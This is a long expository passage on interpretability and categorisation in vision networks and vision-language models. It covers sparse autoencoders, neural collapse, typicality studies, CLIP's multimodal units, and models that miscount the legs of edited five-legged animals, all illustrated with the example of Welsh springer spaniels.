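CRAFT analyses one label at a time, whereas the sparse autoencoders that Bozoukov applied to InceptionV1 learn one large dictionary of directions for all the photographs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) used a dictionary of 2,048 directions for each layer of a vision transformer and kept only the strongest 128 or 384 for each photograph, depending on the layer.

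The researchers had thousands of directions to name, too many to do by hand, so they showed GPT-5.5 the pictures that activated each direction most strongly and asked what the pictures had in common. Their instructions included "white and brown dogs" as a sample answer. That phrase would describe many springers, but the researchers didn't report it as a finding.

GPT-5.5 then judged whether the names of the most active directions fitted a new picture. The names fitted ordinary ImageNet photographs more often than pictures of unfamiliar things or photographs with altered conditions. This is some evidence that the names are meaningful, but GPT-5.5 had also written them, and it was told to reject a name only if it clearly didn't fit.

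Other studies have found directions for dogs at several levels of detail. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) describes one that responds to dogs in general, in both pictures and text, and another that responds to dogs with their tongues out. It also describes one that responds to pugs only in pictures and one that responds to Pomeranians only in text. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) maps the eight main directions for the English springer, using ten ImageNet labels of which the springer is the only dog. A direction that is active only for springers among those labels might respond to any dog, so a test for a breed has to include other breeds.

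The best evidence that a network's answer can depend on such directions comes from a study of bird identification. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) added a simple classifier to CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, to name the species. The researchers then switched off one direction at a time.

| Bird in the photograph | What the direction seemed to detect | Answer after switching it off |
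| --- | --- | --- |
| Tropical kingbird | yellow feathers | Gray kingbird, which has a grey chest |
| Canada warbler | black necklace on the chest | Wilson's warbler, which has no necklace |
| Purple finch | red feathers | Field sparrow, which has similar wing bars but no red |

In each case the new answer is a bird that resembles the first except for the missing feature. Damaging an arbitrary direction would be unlikely to do this three times, so the directions' names are probably close to correct. But these individual examples don't show how often the method works. A similar test for the Welsh springer would switch off a direction for red hair and check whether the answer changed to "English springer".

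### Different dictionaries for the same activations

CRAFT and sparse autoencoders can both describe the same activations in more than one way. In the earlier example, one crop showed only an ear and another only a nose, which was enough to identify the two parts. Suppose instead that there are only two crops, each showing both parts, with activations (4, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 4). The ear and nose parts fit perfectly, since (4, 3, 2) is two ears plus one nose and (2, 3, 4) is one ear plus two noses. But the program could also treat each whole crop as a single part, which fits perfectly too, so the activations don't show which description is right.

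The choice of method also affects the parts. Fel and Boutin's team showed that the main methods all compute tables U and V such that A ≈ UV, and differ only in how they restrict U and V. The figures below are for a ResNet-50, averaged over ten labels. The third column shows how much of the activations the parts failed to reproduce. The last column shows how much the parts changed when the researchers used different sets of 1,000 images. Lower values are better in both columns.

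| Method | Restriction | Error | Change in the parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K-means | only one part per crop | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Principal component analysis | all parts at right angles | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| The factorisation in CRAFT | no negative entries | 0.57 | 0.14 |

K-means gave the most stable parts, but it can't represent a crop as an ear plus a nose. Principal component analysis reproduced the activations best, but its components capture whatever varies most between photographs, so it could miss a dog's head that appears in all of them. CRAFT's factorisation is a reasonable compromise, although an error of 0.57 means its parts leave out much of the layer's activation.

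Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, a result that *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) cites.

The right dictionary can be found under some conditions. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) considered a network that learns labels which depend on some hidden properties of the pictures. They proved that these properties can be recovered from the best possible network if the layer has enough units for everything the labels depend on, each picture has only a few of the properties, and no two combinations that small produce the same activations. The three dog units that also stored a car meet the last condition only if each picture shows a single thing.

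If a layer has too few units, the best network generally distorts the properties, and recovery fails. Nobody knows the true list of properties behind ImageNet's labels, so researchers can't check directly whether a trained classifier meets the conditions. But they can repeat the analysis with different photographs and starting values. A feature for a springer's ear is much more likely to be something the network has learned if it appears every time and removing it changes the network's answer than if it appears in only one dictionary.

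## Whether the network treats a springer as a spaniel, a dog and an animal

A network that uses the same floppy-ear feature for several spaniel breeds might treat spaniels as alike, even though ordinary ImageNet training doesn't reward it for this.

### Equal distances at the end of training

There is a good reason to expect the opposite. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of network on seven collections of pictures, including ImageNet. They continued long after the networks were labelling almost every training picture correctly. For each label, they averaged the network's descriptions of the training pictures (the list x that feeds the last layer), then subtracted the average over all labels. The result is called a centred class mean. As training went on, four things happened together:

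1. The descriptions of all training pictures with the same label moved towards a single point.
2. The centred class means approached equal lengths, with equal angles between every pair.
3. Each class weight vector came to point in the same direction as its class mean.
4. The network's answer came to be the label with the nearest class mean.

Papyan and colleagues called this neural collapse. To see what the second change means for the springers, we can measure angles by their cosine, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two in opposite directions. Suppose there are C class means, all of length 1, and the cosine between every pair is c. Centred means add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero too:

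C + C(C − 1)c = 0, which gives c = −1/(C − 1)

With three labels, the cosine between any two class means is −0.5, so they point 120 degrees apart. With 1,000 labels it is about −0.001, so any two class means are almost at right angles. The mean for English springers is then no closer to the mean for Welsh springers than to the mean for teapots.

Training tends towards this equal spacing because some error remains even when the network labels every training picture correctly. Widening the gap between the score for the correct label and the scores for the others reduces that error further. Equal spacing makes the smallest gap as wide as possible, and keeping two similar breeds close together would narrow it.

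### Similarity in the wrong answers

Yet networks don't make mistakes at random. *Classification of Dog Breeds Using Convolutional Neural Network Models* (2024) describes a classifier for 120 breeds that identified 48 of them correctly every time, but the English foxhound only 67% of the time. The researchers noted that this breed looks like the beagle and the Walker hound, which are hard to tell apart even by eye. Resemblance doesn't explain every low score, though. The classifier did even worse on collies, at 56%, probably because their coats vary so much in colour.

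A network's probabilities for the wrong labels carry information even when its answer is right. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used this information to train a small network to imitate a large one. In this method, called distillation, the small network learns from both the large network's probabilities and the true labels.

*Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (2018) gives an example with four labels, shown in the first two rows below. For a picture of a dog, the network gives both "cow" and "car" very low probabilities, but "cow" is a thousand times more probable than "car". Such small numbers have almost no effect on training, so researchers usually divide the scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. The last row shows the result for a temperature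 of 5.

| | Dog | Cat | Cow | Car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Network's probabilities | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 |
| At a temperature of 5 | 0.580 | 0.374 | 0.037 | 0.009 |

The same paper says that a small network can learn much better from these probabilities than from the large network's top answer alone. This is some evidence that the small probabilities contain information about which things are alike. But they also show how confident the large network is about each picture, as *Multi-objective hybrid knowledge distillation for efficient deep learning in smart agriculture* (2025) points out, so information about similarity may not account for all of the benefit.

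A fully collapsed network would have no such information to pass on about its training pictures, because it would score all the wrong labels equally. For every training photograph of a Welsh springer, it would give "English springer" and "teapot" the same probability.

### How both can be true

Part of the answer is that ordinary networks don't reach the limit. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) stresses that collapse is a matter of degree. Papyan and colleagues also trained their ImageNet networks unusually, with only 600 photographs per label and without cropping or otherwise altering the pictures. Their ResNet classified 64% of new photographs correctly, compared with about 76% for a standard ResNet-50.

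The measurements of collapse also come from training pictures. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that a ResNet18 that had collapsed on its training pictures did not collapse on new ones. (Another team had reported in 2021 that collapse does carry over to new pictures, so this isn't settled.)

If new pictures don't collapse, the network can easily confuse similar breeds even when their class means are equally spaced. Suppose the description of a new Welsh springer is 0.6 times the Welsh class mean plus 0.4 times the English one, and the class weight vectors equal the class means. The scores are then about 0.6 for "Welsh springer", 0.4 for "English springer" and −0.001 for "teapot". This dog's description lies between the two breeds' class means, even though those means are no closer to each other than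 either is to the teapot mean.

Some structure also survives in a network's representations of its training pictures. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten labels of CIFAR-10 into five, so that, for example, aeroplanes and dogs shared one label and cats and ships shared another. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until its representations collapsed into five clusters. Each cluster contained two smaller ones, which matched the original labels. The researchers used a program to find these smaller clusters, then trained a new final layer to tell them apart. It classified over 93% of new pictures correctly, about as many as a network trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters remained after 1,000 passes through the training pictures.

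In this experiment, the network kept dogs apart from aeroplanes although training did not reward it for doing so. The question for the springers is whether a network keeps two labels close when training rewards it for separating them. Yang and colleagues also tested this, by randomly splitting each CIFAR-10 label into two, so that half the dogs had one label and half had another. Early in training, the descriptions formed ten clusters, not twenty. By the end, the two halves of each category had separated but were still closer to each other than to anything else. The effect is probably weaker for two springer breeds, which differ more than two random halves of the same category. It may also depend on the design of the network, since the structure inside the merged labels appeared in ResNets and DenseNets but not in VGG networks.

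### What 42 networks have in their last layer

Related classes also have similar weight vectors in ordinary ImageNet networks. Filus and Domańska (2025), in *How CNNs and ViTs perceive similarities between categories*, calculated the cosine between every pair of class weight vectors in each of 42 networks. When they put the labels in WordNet order, blocks of related labels with high cosines appeared in every network, whereas full collapse would have made all the cosines equal.

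They then used a rank correlation to compare the cosines with how close the labels are in WordNet. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists are in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.375, so the orders do match, but only weakly. The labels closest to a few examples may explain why.

| Label | Closest in WordNet | Closest in a ResNet-101 |
| --- | --- | --- |
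| Tiger shark | hammerhead, white shark, electric ray | white shark, hammerhead, scuba diver |
| Ski | lighter, pick, remote control | snowmobile, alp, ski mask |
| Sleeping bag | mailbag, backpack, purse | mountain tent, stretcher, studio couch |

Some of the disagreement comes from WordNet, which puts a ski closer to a lighter than to a snowmobile, as few people would. But the network also makes mistakes about kinds. It puts scuba divers near sharks, though a diver isn't a fish, probably because they appear in the same photographs. Similarly, two breeds of gundog might have similar class weight vectors partly because people photograph both of them in fields.

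Even when closeness comes from the animals themselves, it doesn't show that the network treats a spaniel as a kind of dog. Spaniels are as close to dogs as dogs are to spaniels, whereas every spaniel is a dog but many dogs aren't spaniels. To show that a network has a category of dogs, researchers need to find something in it that covers all the breeds. Psychologists would also expect some breeds to be better examples of the category than others.

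### Typical bananas and typical dogs

In *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images*, Lake, Zaremba and colleagues (2015) compared people's typicality ratings with those of three networks. They chose eight familiar ImageNet labels, none of them dogs, and found 16 new photographs for each. Thirty people rated how well each photograph fitted their idea of the category, from 1 to 7.

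The researchers measured typicality in the networks by the score for the correct label, y_j = w_j · x. If the class weight vector w_j is a prototype of the category, the score measures how similar the photograph's description, x, is to that prototype. They also tried the label's probability, which falls when a photograph resembles other categories too, and it worked about as well. The table shows the rank correlations between people's ratings and the networks' probabilities. The older method counts small local patterns and doesn't use a neural network.

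| | OverFeat | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | Older method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banana | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Coffee mug | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Pillow | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Teapot | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.07 | −0.23 |
| Average of all eight labels | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

When the researchers divided the people into two groups at random, the correlation between the groups averaged 0.92. So without any training in judging typicality, the networks agreed with people fairly well, though not as well as people agreed with each other. The figures for single labels are rough because each depends on only 16 photographs.

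The class weight vector may not be a prototype in the usual sense. Training moves it away from photographs that the network confuses with the label, so the vector for the Welsh springer may exaggerate whatever distinguishes it from the English springer. Lake and colleagues therefore also built prototypes directly, by averaging a layer's activations for all the training photographs with a label. Prototypes from the last layer before the scores predicted people's ratings as well as the class weight vectors did, and those from earlier layers did worse. Neural collapse also supports treating the vector as a prototype, because it aligns the vector with the average description. A fully collapsed classifier would choose the label with the nearest average, as the prototype account describes. But it would also make all training photographs with the same label equally typical, because they would have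 the same description.

People rated a yellow banana without spots as more typical than a spotted one or a greenish plantain, while OverFeat rated all three about equally. Lake and colleagues suggest that people were comparing the pictures with an ideal banana, not an average one. A breed standard also describes an ideal, so a network that had learned the average Welsh springer might disagree with a show judge about the best example. Unlike people, OverFeat also rated decorative couch pillows as more typical than bed pillows, perhaps because ImageNet has few photographs of bed pillows.

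These eight categories were all labels the networks had trained on. Vemuri, Shah and Varma (2024), in *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?*, tested broader categories, such as birds, for which a robin is a more typical example than a penguin. For each kind of bird, they averaged a network's descriptions of at least 20 pictures, usually with the background removed, then averaged the results for all the kinds to get a prototype of a bird. Over 27 categories, the average correlation with people's typicality rankings was between 0.015 and 0.146 for networks trained on ImageNet. Networks trained on text did much better, scoring up to 0.429.

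The measure of human typicality was unusual, so that result may not mean that ImageNet networks barely distinguish typical birds from atypical ones. The measure was the proportion of people who named a bird when they had 30 seconds to list as many as they could. This depends partly on how often people talk about robins, for example, which a photograph can't show. The correlation also depended heavily on the choice of pictures. When Vemuri and colleagues used only one picture of each bird, it ranged from −0.247 to 0.469 for a VGG-19.

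Filus and Domańska came to a more favourable conclusion in *What is the doggest dog?* (2025), which used three methods to look for the most and least typical members of everyday categories in 42 ImageNet networks. It reports that the networks agreed to a significant degree with each other, and largely with people, about which members were typical. If this is right, a network with no label for "dog" can still arrange the breeds so that some are central and others marginal. But the researchers chose which labels to count as dogs, so the result doesn't show that the network itself separates dogs from everything else.

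### Learning breeds before dogs

Children usually learn these categories in a different order, learning words at a middle level, such as "dog", before broader ones such as "mammal" or narrower ones such as "chihuahua". In 1976 Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues found that adults also identify things fastest and most accurately at this middle level, which psychologists call the basic level. But James Tanaka and Marjorie Taylor reported in 1991 that dog experts use breed categories as readily as "dog".

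An ImageNet classifier is a little like such an expert, because all its dog labels are breeds. But a breeder who thinks first of "Welsh springer" still has the category "dog", and had it before learning any breeds. Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021) point out in *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations* that training on so many breeds produces categories quite unlike an ordinary person's.

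Ahn and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which Joshua Peterson and others tested how much the labels matter by training networks on basic-level and narrower labels. Networks trained on basic-level labels, either from the start or after the narrower ones, predicted people's similarity judgements better than networks trained only on narrower labels. They also extended a new category from a few examples in a more human way. For instance, someone who has seen a few breeds labelled "dog" will apply the word to other breeds too.

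Ahn and colleagues studied one level higher, using 30 basic-level categories from ImageNet, such as bananas and vans, that belong to ten broad groups, such as fruit and vehicles. They trained the same kind of network on either set of labels alone or on both in turn. Then they kept each network's weights fixed and trained a new final layer to sort pictures at each level.

| Labels used in training | Correct on the ten broad groups | Correct on the 30 categories |
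| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 categories only | 90% | 87% |
| Ten broad groups only | 93% | 80% |
| 30 categories, then broad groups | 94% | 85% |
| Broad groups, then 30 categories | 93% | 86% |

The 90% in the first row shows that a network trained to recognise individual kinds produces descriptions with enough information to identify a mammal, but not that the network groups mammals together. Anyone can turn an ImageNet classifier into a dog detector by adding up its probabilities for the 118 dog labels, even if the network is fully collapsed and a spaniel is no closer to a terrier than to a teapot. A person provides the list of labels to add up, just as people provided the labels from which the new final layer learned the broad groups in this experiment.

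The order of training had a clearer effect. The networks that learned the broad groups first and the 30 categories second were the best at recognising altered pictures, especially blurred or noisy ones. They also best predicted people's similarity judgements and the activity in people's visual cortex. Training on the broad groups alone made the networks worse at telling the 30 categories apart. Similarly, when Yang and colleagues trained a network on 20 broad labels, bicycles became mixed together with motorcycles, and crabs with lobsters, although the network still separated both kinds of cycle from buses and trains. A network trained only on "dog" might therefore lose some of the differences between springers.

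### The fox, the cat and the starfish

A better way to test for categories like "animal" is to see which things a network treats as alike when it isn't given a list. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) used the odd-one-out task, in which people see three pictures and choose the one that doesn't belong. For a network, the researchers find the two pictures with the most similar descriptions and count the third as the odd one out. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a cat and a starfish. Most people choose the starfish, but for most vision networks the odd one out is the cat, because the networks rely more on background colour and texture.

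The researchers collected people's answers to three kinds of question. The table shows how often networks' answers matched the majority answer, before and after the researchers fitted the networks to human judgements. Random guesses would match it a third of the time.

| What the question tests | Lowest before fitting | Highest before fitting | Highest after fitting | Agreement among people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
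| Differences between broad categories | 36.1% | 57.4% | 68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine differences within a category | 46.0% | 62.9% | 62.9% | 65.9% |
| Where a category ends | 70.4% | 93.7% | 93.2% | 89.2% |

(A network can score higher than people's agreement with each other because its answers are compared with the majority's, and individuals often disagree with the majority.)

A vision transformer trained as an ordinary classifier scored lowest on broad categories, at 36.1%, which is hardly better than guessing. It also placed lizards near some plants and fruits, which have similar colours, textures or backgrounds. By contrast, classifiers did well on questions that required telling members of a category from outsiders. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that networks represent the similarity between closely related things, such as dog breeds, much better than the similarity between more distant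 things, such as dogs and fish. That seems right for telling members from outsiders, but most of the networks agreed with people only moderately about fine differences within a category.

These results suggest that an ordinary classifier probably puts the Welsh springer near other spaniels and fairly near other dogs. There is much less reason to think that the classifier groups dogs with lizards and fish as animals. Dogs look alike, so a network can group them by appearance, but photographs show little of what a dog and a fish have in common.

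Muttenthaler and colleagues then tried to add the missing structure, using a form of distillation:

1. They took a network trained on captioned pictures and kept its weights fixed. They added a small adjustable part and trained it on people's odd-one-out answers for a few thousand pictures.
2. They used this network, the teacher, to answer millions of odd-one-out questions about ImageNet photographs, with a probability for each possible answer.
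3. They trained other networks to reproduce those probabilities.

After this, every network they fitted matched people's answers on at least 65.7% of the questions about broad categories. Pictures of two dogs moved closer together, and pictures of a poodle and an owl did too, though by less. Pictures of an owl and a truck moved apart. The lizards moved away from the fruit and towards other animals.

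So a network can represent something like the category of animals, but these networks needed information from people to arrange their descriptions that way. Choosing more natural labels may not be enough to produce that arrangement. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested networks trained on Ecoset, the image collection that Mehrer and colleagues made as a more lifelike alternative to ImageNet, and found that they matched people's similarity judgements very poorly.

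The fitted networks were also better at extending categories to new cases. Given one labelled example of each category, they classified new pictures more accurately in 32 of 40 comparisons. They improved on all four BREEDS tests, in which the training and test pictures of a category come from different subgroups. For example, a network might learn "dog" from spaniels and then have to recognise a terrier as a dog.

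## Image-and-language models and the five-legged dog

The networks that Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted needed extra information from people to group lizards with other animals. Captions contain a lot of this kind of information. Someone who posts a picture of a Welsh springer may call it a spaniel, a gundog or just a dog, and may mention what it is doing. Many newer image networks learn from captions instead of a fixed list of labels. Researchers have also joined image networks to language models, and the combined systems can answer questions about a picture.

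### Matching pictures with captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, u, and the other turns a piece of text into a list of the same length, v. The training program takes a batch of pictures from the internet with their captions and compares every picture with every caption. The probability that picture i belongs with caption j is

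p_ij = exp(u_i · v_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(u_i · v_k / τ)

This is the softmax formula with the scores divided by a temperature, τ. The program adjusts both networks to raise the probability of each picture's own caption. It also raises the probability of each caption's own picture among the pictures.

Suppose a batch has three captions, and these are the scores for a photograph of a Welsh springer, already divided by τ.

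| Caption | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Our Welsh springer on the beach | 5 | 148.4 | 0.727 |
| English springer with a pheasant | 4 | 54.6 | 0.268 |
| Coffeepot, hardly used | 0 | 1.0 | 0.005 |

Most of the remaining error comes from the other springer, so training will push the two breeds apart. If the batch had no other dogs, any feature that identified a dog would be enough.

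To use CLIP as a classifier, you write a phrase for each label, such as "a photo of a Welsh springer spaniel". CLIP converts each phrase into a list of numbers, which serves as the weight vector for that class. An ordinary ImageNet classifier has 1,000 of these vectors and needs more training to add another, but CLIP can produce one for any phrase, including "a wet dog behind a sofa".

### Units that respond to a photograph, a drawing and a name

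Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied single units in the half of CLIP that processes pictures. One unit responds to photographs of someone dressed as Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of the character and a picture of the word "spider". A unit in InceptionV1 responds to people's faces but hardly responds to drawings of faces or to text. The researchers compared the CLIP unit with a human brain cell that neuroscientists described in 2005, which responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

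CLIP also has a unit for dogs. Goh and colleagues built an ImageNet classifier that used an average of only three of CLIP's units per label. Its top five guesses included the right label for 56.4% of photographs, which is poor by modern standards but surprisingly good for so few units. The dog unit counted as evidence for the Siberian husky, the papillon, the border collie and other breeds, and other units did the same for kinds of bird and string instrument. Because one unit covers many breeds, this is better evidence of a general category of dogs than similarity between class weight vectors. CLIP was not trained on ImageNet's labels, so it probably learned the category from captions that use the word "dog".

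These units are less like concepts than they first appear. They also respond, more weakly, to things associated with their main subject. A unit for Barack Obama responds to Michelle Obama, and one for morning responds to breakfast. Goh and colleagues therefore compare the units to topics and avoid the term "concept neurons", which might lead people to read too much into them. In a sample of 50 units, they could interpret 76%, while another 18% responded to several unrelated things. One unit in CLIP responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which have little in common except their spelling.

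CLIP can also classify a picture by the words written on it rather than by what it shows. When the researchers wrote "iPod" eight times across a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. A person who read the label wouldn't mistake the meerkat for an iPod. A unit that responds to both a thing and its name connects the two, but it doesn't show that the network can tell them apart.

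### Adding a language model

CLIP can only score text that someone gives it. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a word from the pieces before it. In a common way of combining the two, an image network turns the picture into lists of numbers. A small connecting network converts these into lists of the length that the language model uses for pieces of words. The language model then processes the picture together with a question about it.

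An image-and-language model can describe the Welsh springer as a dog from Wales that flushes game and has a kindly disposition. It can learn all of this from text, without any pictures of the breed. To describe a dog in a photograph this way, it must also recognise the breed, and it can fail to do so even if it can give this description when prompted with the breed's name.

Jeonghwan Kim and Heng Ji tested image-and-language models in *Finer* (2024), using picture sets that included dog breeds. The models could recognise a dog much more reliably than they could name its breed. They also made better use of their stored information about a breed when given text about it than when given a photograph. Yuhui Zhang and colleagues found in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (2024) that such models classified pictures less accurately than CLIP, even when they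 used CLIP's own image network. The information needed for classification was still inside the models, and further training on labelled pictures enabled them to use it.

In *Analyzing and Boosting the Power of Fine-Grained Visual Recognition for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Hulingxiao He and colleagues (2025) examined whether the models failed to extract features from the picture, lacked knowledge of the categories, or failed to match the two. They concluded that matching was the main problem. Training a model with written descriptions of the features, to link pictures with names, improved its accuracy. The models in these three studies are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current ones perform. But the studies show that describing a breed and recognising it are separate abilities. Someone who has memorised the breed standard but never seen a Welsh springer might also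 have trouble recognising one.

### Counting an extra leg

Models usually recognise an animal as common as a dog. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they also look at the particular animal in the picture. The researchers used an image generator to make pictures of well-known animals and then to add one leg to each. They checked the results by hand and kept 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They showed the models each picture at three sizes and used two prompts: "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal."

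| | Correct | Gave the animal's usual number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.00% | 100.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.00% | 100.00% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.52% | 79.67% |
| o3 | 0.92% | 93.77% |
| o4-mini | 0.18% | 97.25% |
| Average | 2.12% | 94.14% |

The second column shows shares of all answers. The 94.14% is described in one passage of the paper as a share of the wrong answers, but that share would be about 96%. All five models named the animals and counted their legs correctly in a sample of unaltered pictures.

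Vo and colleagues showed the altered pictures to 78 volunteers. Those who saw each picture for two seconds counted correctly on 93.75% of the altered animals. Those who saw it for only a fifth of a second were right half the time and gave the usual number 34.44% of the time. So a person who only glances at a five-legged dog may make the same mistake as the models.

### Knowledge that overrides the picture, or a loose association of words

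One explanation is that the model recognises a dog and knows that dogs have four legs, and this knowledge overrides its count of the legs in the picture. Another is that the model has only learned that "four legs" tends to follow "dog" in text, and that this association is so poorly connected to the picture that the model never counts the legs.

Vo and colleagues tested whether a small model, LLaVA-OneVision, encodes the number of legs an animal has. They trained linear probes on activations from different stages of the model to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals.

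| | Mammals, four or five legs | Four or five rectangles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the image network | 95.26% | 99.42% |
| Probe after the connecting network | 91.24% | 98.41% |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.08% | 100.00% |
| The model's own answers | 49.71% | 65.52% |

Guessing would get 50%. The model answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals, though the information needed to tell them from four-legged ones was present through its last layer. This supports the idea that prior knowledge overrides the picture. But the model was also bad at counting rectangles, which have no usual number, so knowledge of animals can't be its only problem. The probe may also have detected traces of the editing instead of the extra leg. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) avoids this problem in its own tests by passing the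 unaltered pictures through the same image generator as the edited ones.

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *CounterCount*, using 554 pairs of pictures that differed only in the number of some part, such as a parrot with two legs and the same parrot with four. They tested 16 models, mostly with extended reasoning switched off. Each question had four possible answers, including the usual number and the true one. The models answered correctly for 91.6% of the ordinary pictures and 49.5% of the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The models chose the usual number for 39.1% of the altered pictures and another wrong number for 11.4%. The usual number therefore made up 77% of their errors on the altered pictures, which poor counting alone wouldn't explain.

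The researchers then changed the test in several ways to find out where the usual number came from.

| Change | Effect on accuracy for altered pictures |
| --- | --- |
| Replace "parrot" in the question with "animal" | almost none |
| Blur everything except the parts to be counted | up 4.3 points |
| Warn that the counts may be unrealistic | up 4.3 points |
| Let the model reason before answering (four models) | up 3.8 points |
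| Increase attention to the parts to be counted (14 models) | up 3.3 points |

The first result rules out the simplest version of the word-association explanation, in which the name in the question prompts the answer. The model must recognise the parrot from the picture. The gain from blurring also suggests that recognition interferes with counting, although a model can still identify the animal from a sharp leg or feather. The gain from increased attention suggests that some of the models had useful information they weren't using. That gain is a best case, though, because the researchers tried 12 settings for each model and reported the best one.

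But these gains are small. Even with a clear warning, the models got only 53.8% of the altered pictures right. If they always had the correct count but gave the usual number instead, the warning should have helped much more. In one of Vo's experiments, the researchers gave o4-mini two labelled examples, one of them a five-legged animal, and a hint that the animal in the question had an unusual number of legs. The share of answers giving the usual number fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, but accuracy rose only from 0.18% to 8.30%, so the model mostly stopped answering "four" without getting the count right. GPT-4.1 did much better with the same help, rising from 9.52% to 60.81%.

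Models that have learned to point at things did far better. Moondream, a very small model that marks each leg before the marks are counted, was right 74.36% of the time. The larger Molmo-72B was right 90.11% of the time when it pointed, although it often answered without pointing. Pointing ties each number to a place in the picture, and the other models seem to have lacked that connection.

So both explanations are partly right. Given a picture, the models can retrieve general knowledge, which takes more than an association between two words. They are much worse at checking that knowledge against the animal in the picture. "Dogs have four legs" is a statement about dogs in general, and it remains true when one dog has three. A person who understands it knows that a particular dog may have a different number.

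Models can sometimes make this distinction. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tests models with pictures of things in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. The questions are either what colour the strawberry in the picture is or what colour strawberries usually are. The study analyses only the pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly, so it doesn't show how often models succeed. But a model that answers "blue" to the first question and "red" to the second has kept what it knows about strawberries in general separate from what it sees in the picture.

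### How newer models perform

The CounterCount study included two commercial models from 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. Gemma-4-31B, whose weights anyone can download, scored 64.6% on the altered pictures. The models had more trouble with missing parts than with extra ones, giving the usual number about two thirds of the time when something had been removed and between 22% and 36% of the time when something had been added.

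Vo's full test also includes altered logos, flags, chessboards and optical illusions. The five original models averaged 17.05% on it, and other models have since scored higher. *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) gives 21.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 28.0% for GPT-5.2, 50.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and 77.4% for ByteDance's Seed2.0 Pro. In October 2026 the comparison site AnotherWrapper listed Seed2.0 Pro's successor, Seed 2.1 Pro, at 83.6%.

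These figures don't give separate results for animals, and AnotherWrapper had scores for only three models, all from ByteDance. Even so, a rise from 17% to over 80% shows that the failure isn't built into this kind of model. The improvement may partly reflect training on similar pictures, since Vo and colleagues published theirs. But *Seeing What Is Actually There* (July 2026) found that counting was still one of the tasks most likely to make models answer according to what is usual rather than what the picture shows. Showing the original picture beside the altered one often helped.

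### The raccoon that looked like a skunk

Knowing a kind also includes knowing which changes matter. In *Concepts, Kinds, and Cognitive Development* (1989), the psychologist Frank Keil described experiments in which children heard about an animal that doctors had altered. In one story, the doctors dyed a raccoon black with a white stripe and put a sac of smelly stuff inside it. The children saw a picture of the result, which looked just like a skunk, and had to say what the animal was now.

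Most of the five-year-olds said it was a skunk. Most of the nine-year-olds said it was still a raccoon, and the seven-year-olds were in between. When the story was about a coffeepot that someone had turned into a bird feeder, children of all ages accepted that it was now a bird feeder. So the older children thought an animal's kind depends on something other than its appearance, while an object's depends on what people have made it into.

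The younger children didn't judge by appearance alone. They said that a raccoon in a skunk costume was still a raccoon, and that a porcupine made to look like a cactus was still a porcupine. In 1991 Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman found that even four-year-olds thought a dog would stop being a dog if it lost its insides, but not if it lost its fur.

The models' mistake with the extra leg is almost the opposite of the five-year-olds' mistake with the raccoon. The children thought the animal had become a different kind because it looked different, while the models still recognised the dog but missed its extra leg. A nine-year-old can recognise both the kind and the change, and would say that the animal is a dog with five legs.

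Showing a model a photograph of a Welsh springer dyed black, with the red hair growing back at the roots, would be a better test than asking it Keil's questions in words. People have written so much about dye, surgery and descent that the model could answer those questions without using a picture. To name the breed in the photograph, it would have to detect the red roots and apply the fact that dye doesn't change a dog's breed.

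## A concept, or a substitute that does the same work?

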